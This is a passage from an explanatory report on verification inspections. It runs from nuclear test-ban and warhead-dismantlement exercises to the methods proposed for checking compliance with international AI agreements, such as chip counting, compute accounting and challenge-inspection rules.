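The CTBTO closed several gaps, most importantly for xenon, which had provided the best evidence in Jordan. Argon-37 is more worrying, because inspectors in Jordan used what was then the world's only portable laboratory for analysing argon, and more than a decade later the CTBTO was still developing its own field capability. Drilling has advanced even less, although it could bring up radioactive debris from the explosion cavity, which would be much harder for a host to explain than gas in the soil.

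### The next exercise

The CTBTO planned to hold the third large exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025, according to its announcement *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*. It later moved the exercise to Namibia and postponed it to 2026. In 2024 it held a build-up exercise in Hungary with 40 stand-in inspectors and nearly 100 tonnes of equipment, according to Scoop.

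By mid-October 2026, teams in Namibia's Erongo region had begun searching about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had prepared. Hartman put the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars (*N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). The area includes the Khan and Rössing mines, and parts of the region have soil naturally rich in uranium (Namib Times, *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight*, 2026). This should make radiation surveys harder than in Jordan, because inspectors have to distinguish suspicious readings from the local background.

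In other respects the Namibian exercise was more artificial. The organisers used invented data and no explosives or radioactive material, whereas in Jordan they had set off real explosions and put radioactive gas into samples. So the Namibian exercise might not reveal that an instrument was unable to detect the gas. The field work was due to end on 20 November, and the CTBTO does not appear to have published any results by early December.

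## What did the UK–Norway exercises show about checking a warhead inspectors may not see?

Inspectors checking that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead cannot send whatever they collect to a laboratory and discuss the results with their hosts, as inspectors could in Jordan, because detailed measurements would reveal the warhead's design. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other countries build nuclear weapons, and forbids its other members to seek such help. The secrecy therefore binds both the inspectors and the host, and they cannot agree to relax it.

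Britain and Norway rehearsed three visits of this kind between 2008 and 2010. With a cooperative host, inspectors could follow a sealed object through dismantlement and be fairly sure that nobody had swapped it, but they could not establish that it had been a warhead to begin with.

### Ten imaginary bombs

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the scenario, in which the nuclear-armed Kingdom of Torland has ten "Odin" gravity bombs left. Torland invites inspectors from the Republic of Luvania, which has no nuclear weapons, to verify that it dismantles one. The work ends when the pit, the bomb's plutonium core, reaches a monitored store.

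The two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the host, Torland, and Britain playing the inspecting country, Luvania. The hosts therefore had no warhead secrets to reveal, and each team saw the problem from the other side. The swap also made the exercise less realistic, because the British inspectors came from a country that builds warheads and the Norwegian hosts had to guess which details a real weapons laboratory would most want to protect.

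The planners made existing buildings at a Norwegian nuclear site look like a weapons complex, using a generic layout that could belong to any country. Their mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that cannot fuel a nuclear weapon. The host team had no orders to cheat. The Norwegian team held a dry run in November 2008 with British colleagues present, and the UK-Norway Initiative afterwards noted "significant work left to do".

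### December 2008: deciding what inspectors could do

A month after the dry run, the British team arrived for a familiarisation visit. According to the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, the team came to negotiate the scope of the later inspection and to see the buildings where it would take place.

The inspectors toured the site and worked out where they would need seals, detectors and people. They wanted two independent safeguards at every point, so that if one failed they could use the other to find out what had happened. They also asked to measure the bomb outside its container, which would have shown that the reading came from the bomb and not from something packed beside it. The Norwegians suspected a ploy and refused. The inspectors admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape.

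The hosts preferred to agree to requests "in principle", which left them room to change their minds. Norway and Britain later recommended this to real hosts for a better reason, which is that individually harmless answers may reveal a secret when combined. A host should therefore see all the requests before it finally grants any.

Both teams left thinking they had settled most issues, but the draft agreement lacked detail. Between visits, the organisers tried to fill the gaps by issuing minutes of an imaginary meeting, but many of the British players never read them. In June, the teams still had many details to negotiate before the inspectors could start work.

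### June 2009: following the container

Each morning of the monitoring visit, the two teams met in an inspector station, a room in a low-security area where the inspectors could analyse data on their own equipment. They then entered the high-security area. The hosts checked their identities, took their phones and watches, searched them with a metal detector, and issued numbered notepads that the hosts collected and read at the end of each session.

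Before the bomb arrived, the inspectors used hand-held gamma and neutron detectors to search the dismantlement rooms for hidden radioactive material. Using both made concealment harder, because a shield that stops gamma rays may let neutrons through. The inspectors then put seals on the inside of the building. From then on, they checked every person, tool and container going in or out, except for sealed containers that the hosts said held the bomb or its parts.

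The hosts supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to tell whether anyone had replaced one with an identical copy. They put glue mixed with glitter on each seal, where it set in a random pattern. They photographed the patterns and later flicked between old and new pictures on a screen so that any change would stand out. This worked well but took a long time because there were so many seals. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the vehicles were "almost impossible to seal" to the inspectors' satisfaction.

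The bomb arrived in a transport container, and the information barrier confirmed that the container held the declared radioactive material. Staff then took the bomb apart in stages over several days. *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), by NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute that took part, includes photographs of two steps that the inspectors could not watch. One shows staff taking the bomb out of its container, and the other shows the pit inside the bomb with a hatch removed.

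The inspectors tracked the pit through these hidden steps by elimination. After each stage, they used the information barrier on the container that supposedly held the pit. They checked all the other containers with ordinary detectors, which could reveal no secrets if those containers held no radioactive material. If the pit's container passed and nothing else in the rooms or leaving them was radioactive, the pit had to be where the hosts said it was.

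That reasoning depends on inspectors checking everywhere else. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of America's warheads, later pointed out that this is difficult. In Norway, the hosts had covered some of the dismantlement tools with shrouds. The inspectors could not seal those tools, and a shroud might have hidden a shielded box large enough to hold the pit.

The hosts also lost control at times, because they had too few staff to both escort the inspectors and help them with technical work. When inspectors outnumbered hosts, some could take measurements unsupervised. An employee who knew nothing about the exercise also damaged a seal by pulling on a sealed door, and the organisers supplied imaginary camera footage to explain the damage. The inspectors' second safeguard was meant for this kind of accident.

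At the end, the inspectors reported "a high degree of confidence" that the declared bomb and its containers had gone through the dismantlement process, and the hosts reported that they had protected their secrets. Both teams reached these conclusions despite what the two governments called "obvious weaknesses" in the technology, the procedures and the hosts' security.

Their confidence is hard to interpret because nobody had tried to cheat. The two governments identified several moments when a host could have diverted material or faked a measurement, but doubted that a real host would take the risk, since it could not have predicted these opportunities or counted on getting them again. Their argument is reasonable for a lapse such as an inspector looking the wrong way. It is less convincing for weaknesses in the building or the tools, which a host can study for years and use again on the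 other nine bombs.

### How the information barrier works

The barrier used in Norway consisted of a germanium detector and an electronic unit. The detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming from a sealed container. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the readings can identify the material inside and may reveal more than the host is willing to share. The electronic unit compared the readings with those expected from the declared material. It showed a green light if it found enough of that material and a red one if it did not, then deleted the data.

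The host has to be sure that the unit does not store or transmit the readings, and the inspectors have to be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green regardless of what is in the container. If either side built the unit alone, the other would have no reason to trust it. Even with a shared design, each side would want to be the last to handle the unit before it is used. A device for checking AI chips without exposing a model's weights would face the same problem.

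Norway and Britain tried to solve this by designing the unit together. Each country built a prototype from standard commercial parts, and the UK-Norway Initiative (2012) reported that they completed a second jointly agreed system in 2010. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and could then take the old one apart. The design followed principles similar to those Geelhood (2001) set out for such equipment: simple, well-documented software, little or no operating system, and no active unused hardware.

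After a measurement, the inspectors could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. The host needs to keep that module because it might retain traces of the readings. But it is also the most likely place to hide a program that always shows a green light, so inspectors have to settle their doubts about it before the measurement.

### Choosing a unit at random

One way to do this is to make several identical units. The host examines all of them to satisfy itself that none can leak. The inspectors then pick one at random for the measurement and take others away to dismantle. They never handle the unit that measures the warhead, so they cannot bug it, and the host does not know which unit they will choose.

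Suppose the host supplies n units and has rigged r of them. The inspectors choose one for the measurement and k others to take apart. The host succeeds only if the measuring unit is rigged and all the dismantled ones are clean. Using C(n, k) again for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance of that is:

P(success) = (r / n) × C(n − r, k) / C(n − 1, k)

The table gives the results for ten units, with one used and three dismantled. It assumes inspectors always recognise a rigged unit when they take it apart.

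| Rigged units out of ten | Chance that inspectors find a rigged unit | Chance that the host uses one undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The host's best chance of cheating successfully is about 13%, and to get it the host must accept a 53% chance that the inspectors find a rigged unit. This is better for the inspectors than random access to rooms, where opening a fifth of them finds a single hidden cache only 20% of the time. Choosing units at random works better because the inspectors need only one unit that hasn't been rigged, whereas every room stays suspect until someone opens it. But it doesn't protect against a flaw in the shared design that both teams have overlooked, because every unit will have it.

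In the 2009 exercise, the teams only simulated checking the equipment that the hosts supplied, so the exercise did not test whether such checks would work. In 2010, they tried selecting equipment at random and using seals.

### December 2010: a host that put security first

In the third exercise, Britain, which has nuclear weapons, hosted inspectors from Norway, which has none, at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site. The building had low security and no role in dismantling real warheads, but its staff imitated the checkpoints and searches of a weapons complex. The Norwegian team included people who had worked as OPCW inspectors or played hosts in the earlier exercises. The planners told the British hosts to put security first, act as though they had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests without volunteering help.

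On the first day, the inspectors asked for plans of the building, its GPS coordinates, and how staff would transport the bombs. The hosts refused all three requests. They also declined to explain how the bomb's container was built, so the inspectors could not judge how well a seal or a radiation detector would work on it.

The hosts limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes, citing rules on explosives and radiation. The UK-Norway Initiative acknowledged that the hosts also wanted to make the visitors easier to manage. The inspectors thought "the facility" meant the room with the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing. Changing used up a significant part of the 75 minutes.

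The inspectors picked two sets of seals at random. They took one set away for destructive testing, while the other stayed in a clear bag that the hosts carried and the inspectors watched. The hosts then applied the seals to the container, and one inspector approached to check them. Although the random selection had worked, both sides lost sight of the seals at some point on the way to the container, which broke the chain of custody and left an opportunity to replace them.

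The Norwegians achieved the formal aims of the visit but had little confidence in what they had learned. They could not identify the routes a host might use to remove material, or see how the building fitted into the rest of the dismantlement process. They compared the visit to a hybrid of a routine inspection and a challenge inspection.

The organisers concluded that a cooperative host makes inspections easier and raises confidence. The comparison with 2009 does not prove this, because the country, players, building and length of visit also changed. But the exercise clearly shows how restrictions kept inspectors from gathering evidence. Inspectors who are not allowed to walk up to a wall cannot tell whether it has a door in it. Low confidence was therefore the correct response to the evidence, and perhaps a better one than the high confidence of 2009.

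### Trust and confidence

A year later, officials from 12 countries without nuclear weapons and from the United States met British and Norwegian experts in London. According to the UK-Norway Initiative, they accepted that inspectors working under such restrictions could never be completely certain. They discussed how much confidence would be enough but did not agree on an answer. They also considered purpose-built dismantlement sites, which would have fewer unrelated secrets to protect, but expected them to be too expensive.

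Researchers at King's College London then helped design exercises in which students played the inspectors and hosts. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports six of these exercises since 2013, with students from universities in six countries, including Russia, Egypt and South Africa. The researchers controlled the technical information and the human factors, and used questionnaires, interviews and observation to study how both affected the overall assessment of the inspection. They were still analysing the results in 2015.

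The study distinguished trust, a belief about another party's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. A state may trust its neighbour completely yet have no way to notice if the neighbour cheats. Verification has to work when a state distrusts its neighbour but is confident of catching it if it cheats.

Inspectors can easily confuse confidence in their findings with trust in their hosts. In 2009 the inspectors and hosts grew friendlier over the course of the exercise, and the two governments said this needed managing to keep both sides professionally detached. Some of the inspectors' high confidence that year may have been trust in hosts who were helpful and, as it happened, honest.

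By 2015 the two governments also had a clearer idea of what gives good reason for confidence. It helped when inspectors isolated the bomb parts and kept custody of them, and when they understood the site's normal work well enough to notice a departure from it. Vague or inconsistent statements from the host damaged confidence most. The governments therefore wanted to agree on detailed procedures well before any visit. They thought ad hoc visits would probably have little value, because a cautious host would impose heavy restrictions.

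Challenge inspections are ad hoc, and twenty years before the warhead exercises Britain had shown that practice inspectors could visit its nuclear weapons sites at short notice and learn something useful. Those inspectors were looking for chemical weapons, so the hosts could cover the nuclear secrets and leave everything else open. In the warhead exercises, the inspectors had to check the secret object itself. That makes it much harder to keep the secret in a short-notice inspection, because hosts and inspectors must first agree on a way to measure the object without revealing it.

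### Was it a warhead?

The inspectors' 2009 report covers what happened to the object after it arrived, but does not establish what the object was. Norway and Britain used the term "initialization problem", and others use "authentication problem", for the question of how inspectors can know that a box said to contain a warhead really does. If they cannot know, a host could dismantle a dummy in front of them and keep the real warhead.

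The green light in Norway meant only that the container held enough cobalt-60, which stood in for plutonium. A lump of plutonium with no bomb around it would have passed too. A host might also remove some of the plutonium from a real warhead beforehand, or build a dummy that gives off the right radiation. The inspectors compared the bomb's outer casing with measurements and serial numbers in documents that the hosts had partly blacked out. This made a crude fake less likely, but a government can forge documents and build a casing to match them.

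Engineers improved the barrier over the next few years. It now measured the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 instead of looking for cobalt-60. It checked only whether the ratio was above an agreed threshold, as it is in weapons-grade plutonium, so the exact ratio could stay secret. In autumn 2012 the team tested the barrier on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency. They then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested the barrier again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

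The team also wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, to find out which would be easier for a suspicious party to check. Ada is fairly easy to read, but inspectors must also trust the compiler, the complex program that turns it into machine instructions. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to what the machine executes.

These tests show that the barrier could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. In 2015 Norway and Britain still called it a research tool and were working out how to interpret its results for an unknown object in the field. In 2010 they had planned to add a check for a minimum mass, which the host would have to declare. Even with that check, they expected such a device to confirm only that its measurements were consistent with a nuclear weapon.

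Britain's work with the United States suggests that warheads are hard to check even when the two countries, unlike Britain and Norway, can legally share warhead information. Since 2001, the two allies have tried out instruments on real warheads and components. The National Nuclear Security Administration reported that no single technique had confirmed every attribute that a state might declare. A combination of techniques could be very robust, especially if it included methods that fire radiation into the object and measure what comes out. But those methods can reveal classified details, and safety rules limit their use around warheads.

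Another approach is to compare each object with a template, a stored radiation pattern taken from a known warhead. The template can stay behind an information barrier, and a dummy would have to match it closely to pass. But somebody must first be sure that the object used to make the template was genuine. Delegates at the London workshop thought inspectors would be more likely to gain enough confidence if they could follow weapons through more of their life. For instance, a bomb inspectors first tagged at an operational air base is more likely to be real than one the host brings out of a closed store, because a country that keeps dummies on its air bases weakens its own defence.

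### An argument between allies

In 2010 and 2011 the United States and Britain rehearsed a more realistic dismantlement. Playing two fictional nuclear powers, Tachonia and Avalonia, they spent about 18 months negotiating equipment and procedures. In November 2011, American monitors visited the Burghfield weapons plant in England, where British staff dismantled a detailed mock-up containing real fissile material and simulated explosives.

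Much of the technical side of the exercises worked. The teams created a monitored space inside the dismantlement area with cameras, tamper-evident panels, seals and radiation detectors at its exits. In *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement*, Tanner, Benz and colleagues (2014) judged the approach effective, although the individual technologies needed more development.

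An argument over who could check the equipment caused trouble between the monitors and the hosts in a U.S.-U.K. exercise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes an account of the dispute from Hauck and Russell's *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (2016). The monitors did not expect to have to justify their tests for rigged equipment or their reasons for rejecting a device. The hosts expected an equal say, because a badly run test could lead the monitors to report wrongly that they could not verify the dismantlement. The monitors found the hosts' requests for reasons "intrusive and controlling". When the monitors brushed them off, the hosts began to doubt that the monitors were sincere about cooperating.

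Each side had a sensible reason for its position, and they were close allies who could discuss classified designs. The dispute suggests that joint design needs both shared drawings and rules about who may question whose tests.

Two earlier exercises had shown how easily a host's caution can cause suspicion. At Burghfield in 2002, British staff answered American visitors' questions freely after some preparation, and revealed nothing sensitive. At the Pantex plant in Texas in 2006, staff gave scripted answers, and the British visitors wondered at first whether they were talking to real employees.

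### One misplaced container

Germany and France organised a multinational exercise called NuDiVe at the Jülich research centre in Germany in April 2022. The hosts were friendly, and the equipment was better than in 2009 and included a system for comparing radiation templates. The inspectors still concluded that they could not confirm that all the nuclear material was accounted for.

The reports from NuDiVe's hosts and inspectors agree on how the problem began. After staff had dismantled the mock warhead, the inspectors were due to put an electronic seal on the container of nuclear material before it was moved. The hosts wrongly believed that the only laptop that could set up the seal had to stay in the equipment room, so they proposed moving the container there. A lone inspector agreed without consulting the team leader. Nobody had swept or sealed that room, because no nuclear material was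 supposed to enter it.

The inspectors tried to fill the gap with camera footage, but it raised further doubts. It showed the unsealed container unattended while the inspector and several hosts talked in the corridor. One host came in, searched through a box of equipment and left. Later the same host leaned over the container while the inspector was busy with the seal. A second inspector then arrived, cleared the room and had another colleague replace the first inspector, but soon afterwards the only camera with a view of the container failed for about 20 minutes. The inspectors decided they could not rule out distraction or even bribery during that time.

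The hosts called the move a mistake on both sides and insisted that nobody could have diverted any material. They may well have been right, but the inspectors had to verify this without relying on the hosts' word. The inspectors' decision was stricter than that of the 2009 team, which had reported high confidence despite gaps in escorting and tools it could not seal. Two careful teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about imperfect custody, which is a problem for any treaty that does not specify in advance how large a gap inspectors may accept.

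NuDiVe's evaluators traced the failure to ordinary causes. The pandemic had reduced the teams and left little time for practice, and there had been no dry run. The two sets of written instructions disagreed about how many inspectors could do each task. At one point six hosts surrounded one inspector, and the evaluators recommended that inspectors always work in pairs. They also found that hosts had connected an unchecked device to the electronic seal. When that device failed, the hosts brought in a second unchecked device to confirm that the seal was sound.

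The inspectors would have liked to measure the container again on a different cart and to test the first cart for material stuck to it, but the container and the cart had left the building by the time they discovered the camera failure.

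## What would inspectors need to establish at an AI compute facility?

The inspectors at Jülich lost sight of a single container. At a compute facility, inspectors might have to track tens of thousands of chips, and even a perfect record of where the chips had been would not show what they had computed. The table lists what an agreement on AI could require a host to prove, roughly from easiest to hardest.

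| What the host must show | Physical evidence | Documents | Evidence from the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facility is what the host declared | Satellite and heat images, power supply, cooling equipment | Floor plans, electricity records | Little needed |
| It holds the declared number and type of chips | A count, identifiers on the chips, signs of tampering | Inventory, purchase and customs records | Chips that report their own identity |
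| Nobody has moved any chips | Seals, cameras, checks at the exits | Shipping records | Signal delays that show roughly where a chip is |
| No training run went over the limit | Power use, cables between groups of chips | Register of computing jobs | Activity logs, repeat runs of declared jobs |
| The host trained and used a model as stated | Very little | Training code and data, staff interviews | Saved copies of the model, tests of the model |

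### Buildings and chips

A large data centre is hard to miss. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using satellites to look for its cooling units and heat, and energy consumption to estimate roughly how much computing it does. The paper also lists ways to hide a data centre, such as building it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train large models in undersea data centres, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them.

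Confirming that a declared building is a data centre is easy, but it does not show that the country has no others. A challenge inspection could settle a suspicion about one warehouse, because thousands of chips cannot run without heavy power and cooling equipment, but someone would first have to suspect the right warehouse. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings. The supply chain for advanced chips has few companies, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

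Inspectors can count declared chips without new technology. Scher and Thiergart think they could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras. Inspectors would also have to identify the type of chip, because one fast chip can do the work of several slow ones. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. It would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three servers with eight H100s each would exceed that limit and fit in a small room, so the smallest sites covered by the draft might not look like large data centres from the outside.

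*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts methods from nuclear inspections to check long lists of chips quickly. The host declares a unique identifier for every chip. Inspectors pick some identifiers at random, and the host has to show them those chips. Suppose a host has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500 of them. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips, or 1% of the total, they have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If the host has moved only ten, their chance falls to about 10%, but ten chips would be of little use to a host trying to cheat.

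This method cannot reveal chips that the host left off the list. To find those, Baker proposes that inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and read some of their identifiers, search the rooms that supposedly hold no chips, and compare the building with its plans to check for secret rooms. Some of the team would watch the exits so that staff could not move chips between rooms ahead of the search. The British worried about the same tactic at their ammunition depots.

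Cameras would have to show that the chips were not moved between visits. Baker would also make facilities keep each chip for a minimum period after delivery. Otherwise, a host could evade an awkward request for a chip by claiming to have just shipped it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart describe a remote alternative in which a chip exchanges signals with servers around the world, and the delays show roughly where it is. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

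Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips and three against tampering, and tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable. The evidence is the record of similar methods with missiles and nuclear material, which do not contain billions of microscopic parts. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip, except perhaps by destroying it. An inspector can therefore confirm that a chip is present and looks untouched, but not that it contains only what its designer says.

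### Was there a forbidden training run?

Knowing how many chips a facility has sets an upper limit on how much it could have computed. Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The 2025 draft treaty would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second. If it manages half of that in practice, the computing time needed to reach the ban is:

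10²⁴ ÷ (0.5 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.0 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 560,000 chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The next table shows what this means for facilities of different sizes.

| H100s in the facility | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP using every chip | Share of one month's chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 78% |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 8% |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 0.8% |

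Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", which resembles the mass balance at a chemical plant. The host keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A host with 10,000 chips would have to account for more than 92% of a month's chip-hours, and one with 100,000 chips for more than 99%. A host with 10,000 chips could also spread the run over a year, hiding only about 0.6% of its chip-hours. The accounts therefore have to be most precise at the largest facilities and cover long periods and every site that might contribute to a run.

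Checking the register is harder than checking a chemical plant's books. The plant's suppliers and customers keep their own records of feedstock and product, but a computing job may leave no trace outside the building. Wasil and colleagues name doctored logs as an obvious way to cheat. Inspectors could ask the host to repeat a sample of its declared jobs and see whether the results match. To protect the host's secrets, the jobs would be repeated in a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Scher and Thiergart also doubt that inspectors could tell training from ordinary use by power consumption alone if a government was trying to fool them.

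They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, which takes far more bandwidth than sending text answers. A host could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check this by examining the cables and network equipment, without reading any code. However, a single group of 128 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit in about six months, so this method would suit a higher limit better or need other checks.

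Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation today, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. Their proposals use cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from pieces of data. A commitment does not reveal the data, but it lets the owner prove later that nobody has changed them. While the host's chips are working, the chips or special network devices produce commitments for the code and data. The host later sends the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Software there checks whether the originals match the commitments and whether the job obeyed the rules, and reports only the result to the inspectors.

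The neutral data centre would be an information barrier the size of a building. Norway and Britain had to convince each other that a much simpler device contained no hidden functions. The data centre would be useless if the host had chips or cables that produced no commitments, so inspectors would still have to search the site for them. Some AI chips already have features that could produce commitments. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build the network devices in as little as several months, but they acknowledge many open questions about cost and large-scale use.

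*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sounds more optimistic because it rates physical inspection as "currently deployable". The two assessments are compatible, since inspectors could count chips now but could not reliably establish what they had been used for. The survey notes that inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It cites an auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample hardware, which the framework's developers did not yet consider feasible.

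### Is the model what the host says it is?

An agreement might allow a model only if the host trained it in a certain way or it lacks certain abilities. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and checking that the tested model's weights match those in use. They warn that current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government. Testers also have no reliable way to measure many of the relevant properties.

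The 2025 draft treaty would require much more access. Before a training run between the treaty's two thresholds, a state would have to give the treaty's technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the computing the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could ask for copies of the model during the run. This could work for a declared run with a cooperative host, but a challenge team that arrived after a secret run would depend on whatever the host had kept.

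Checking how a host uses a model it already has is harder still. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could more easily detect the creation of a new AI than dangerous work by an existing one, such as research towards superintelligence. They found the limited abilities of the models available in August 2025 somewhat reassuring, but models have improved a great deal since. Scher and Thiergart would use strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitor that centre closely.

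Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors would have to determine whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. They contrast AI chips with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. The contrast is less sharp for the chemicals that routine inspectors deal with. The West German trial, for example, took place at a plant whose product went into medicines but could also have helped make a weapon. But those inspectors could settle most of their doubts by comparing quantities, and no such calculation can show what a model can do.

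Inspectors would need considerable expertise to judge a model, and that expertise is expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

### How much can human inspectors do?

Scher and Thiergart believe that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. The 2025 draft follows that approach. It assumes that chip owners could bypass today's remote monitoring, so it would keep inspectors at the facilities, or keep the chips switched off, until better devices were ready. Harack and colleagues consider people too unreliable and too great a security risk for an agreement to depend on them alone, but would use inspectors as a parallel check that governments could set up quickly.

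The warhead exercises give some support to both views. Inspectors noticed a break in the custody of a container, which a sensor might have missed, but a lone inspector had helped cause the break. At a compute facility, human inspectors are most convincing when they check claims about buildings and chips. An inspector standing next to a rack cannot see whether it is being used to train a model or answer questions.

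Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs, and argues that each additional check may also reveal something valuable to a rival. Better AI tools make this worse because they let inspectors infer more secrets from the same records. Limiting access protects the secrets but leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more checks.

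### Who may send inspectors, and who may stop them

The earliest proposals cover inspection methods in more detail than voting. Baker would use challenge inspections to resolve suspicions about particular places, such as a possible undeclared data centre. Wasil and colleagues present short-notice, OPCW-style inspections as one option for data centres, and leave how an international body should make decisions to later research.

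Under the 2025 draft treaty, any party may request a challenge inspection, and the Executive Council may also propose one after studying the information it has received. The Council must approve the inspection by consensus. It begins with two members, the United States and China, so either can block any inspection, including one on its own territory. Once the Council has agreed, the host must give access within 24 hours. The accused and the accuser must both approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

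Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reversed the convention's voting rule, which favours going ahead with an inspection. Under their draft, a single objection can stop an inspection, even if it comes from the accused. The draft partly compensates for this by putting inspectors in declared facilities, protecting whistleblowers, and letting China and the United States use their own satellites and intelligence services. A veto might also look like an admission of guilt. But these measures would work least well at a secret site in either country, where a challenge inspection would be most useful.

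Another draft of the same article keeps the 24-hour deadline but replaces consensus with a majority vote. On a council of two, a majority would still mean both members, so the change would matter only on a larger council. With five members, for instance, three could send inspectors to a country that objected.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that inspections could begin without a state requesting them. A global monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any readings that facilities volunteered. An anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection. Their reason is that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, and no state has ever requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

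An automatic trigger would spare governments the political damage of making an accusation, but it would also produce false alarms. If the network checked 1,000 innocent facilities once a week and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 checks, it would order about 52 needless inspections a year. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but let more cheating go undetected, so states would probably argue over the threshold instead of over individual requests. A host could also keep its activity just below the threshold, or decline to volunteer data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues accept that the calibration of the triggers still has to be worked out.

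| Rule | Who can start an inspection | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | Three quarters of the Executive Council, without the accuser or the accused |
| Test-ban treaty | Any member | The Executive Council, if fewer than 30 of its 51 members approve |
| Scher and colleagues, draft of 2025 | Any party or the Council | Any Council member, including the accused |
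| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | An automatic alarm or a member's request | No blocking vote proposed |

The proposals also differ on who should carry out the inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organisation, because they think arrangements between two states would not be enough. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, studied the same database of past treaties at the same Uppsala event. They found that international bodies ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but still recommended bilateral oversight between governments and AI laboratories first and an international inspectorate later. The database cannot show that international inspectors are better at catching cheats, because 13 cases are few and it records what treaties provide for rather than how well they worked.

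In Daley's imagined agreement, a secretariat run jointly by the two countries would compare records of chip use with inventories and request access if something looked wrong. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than a calculation of how many inspections would catch a cheat. Governments would presumably bargain over the draft treaty's limit of 20 in a similar way.

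### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government has accepted anything like these rules. Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that politics has limited nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI. The most relevant talks are between the United States and China. They grew out of a May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which warns that worries about access and verification could disrupt the talks.

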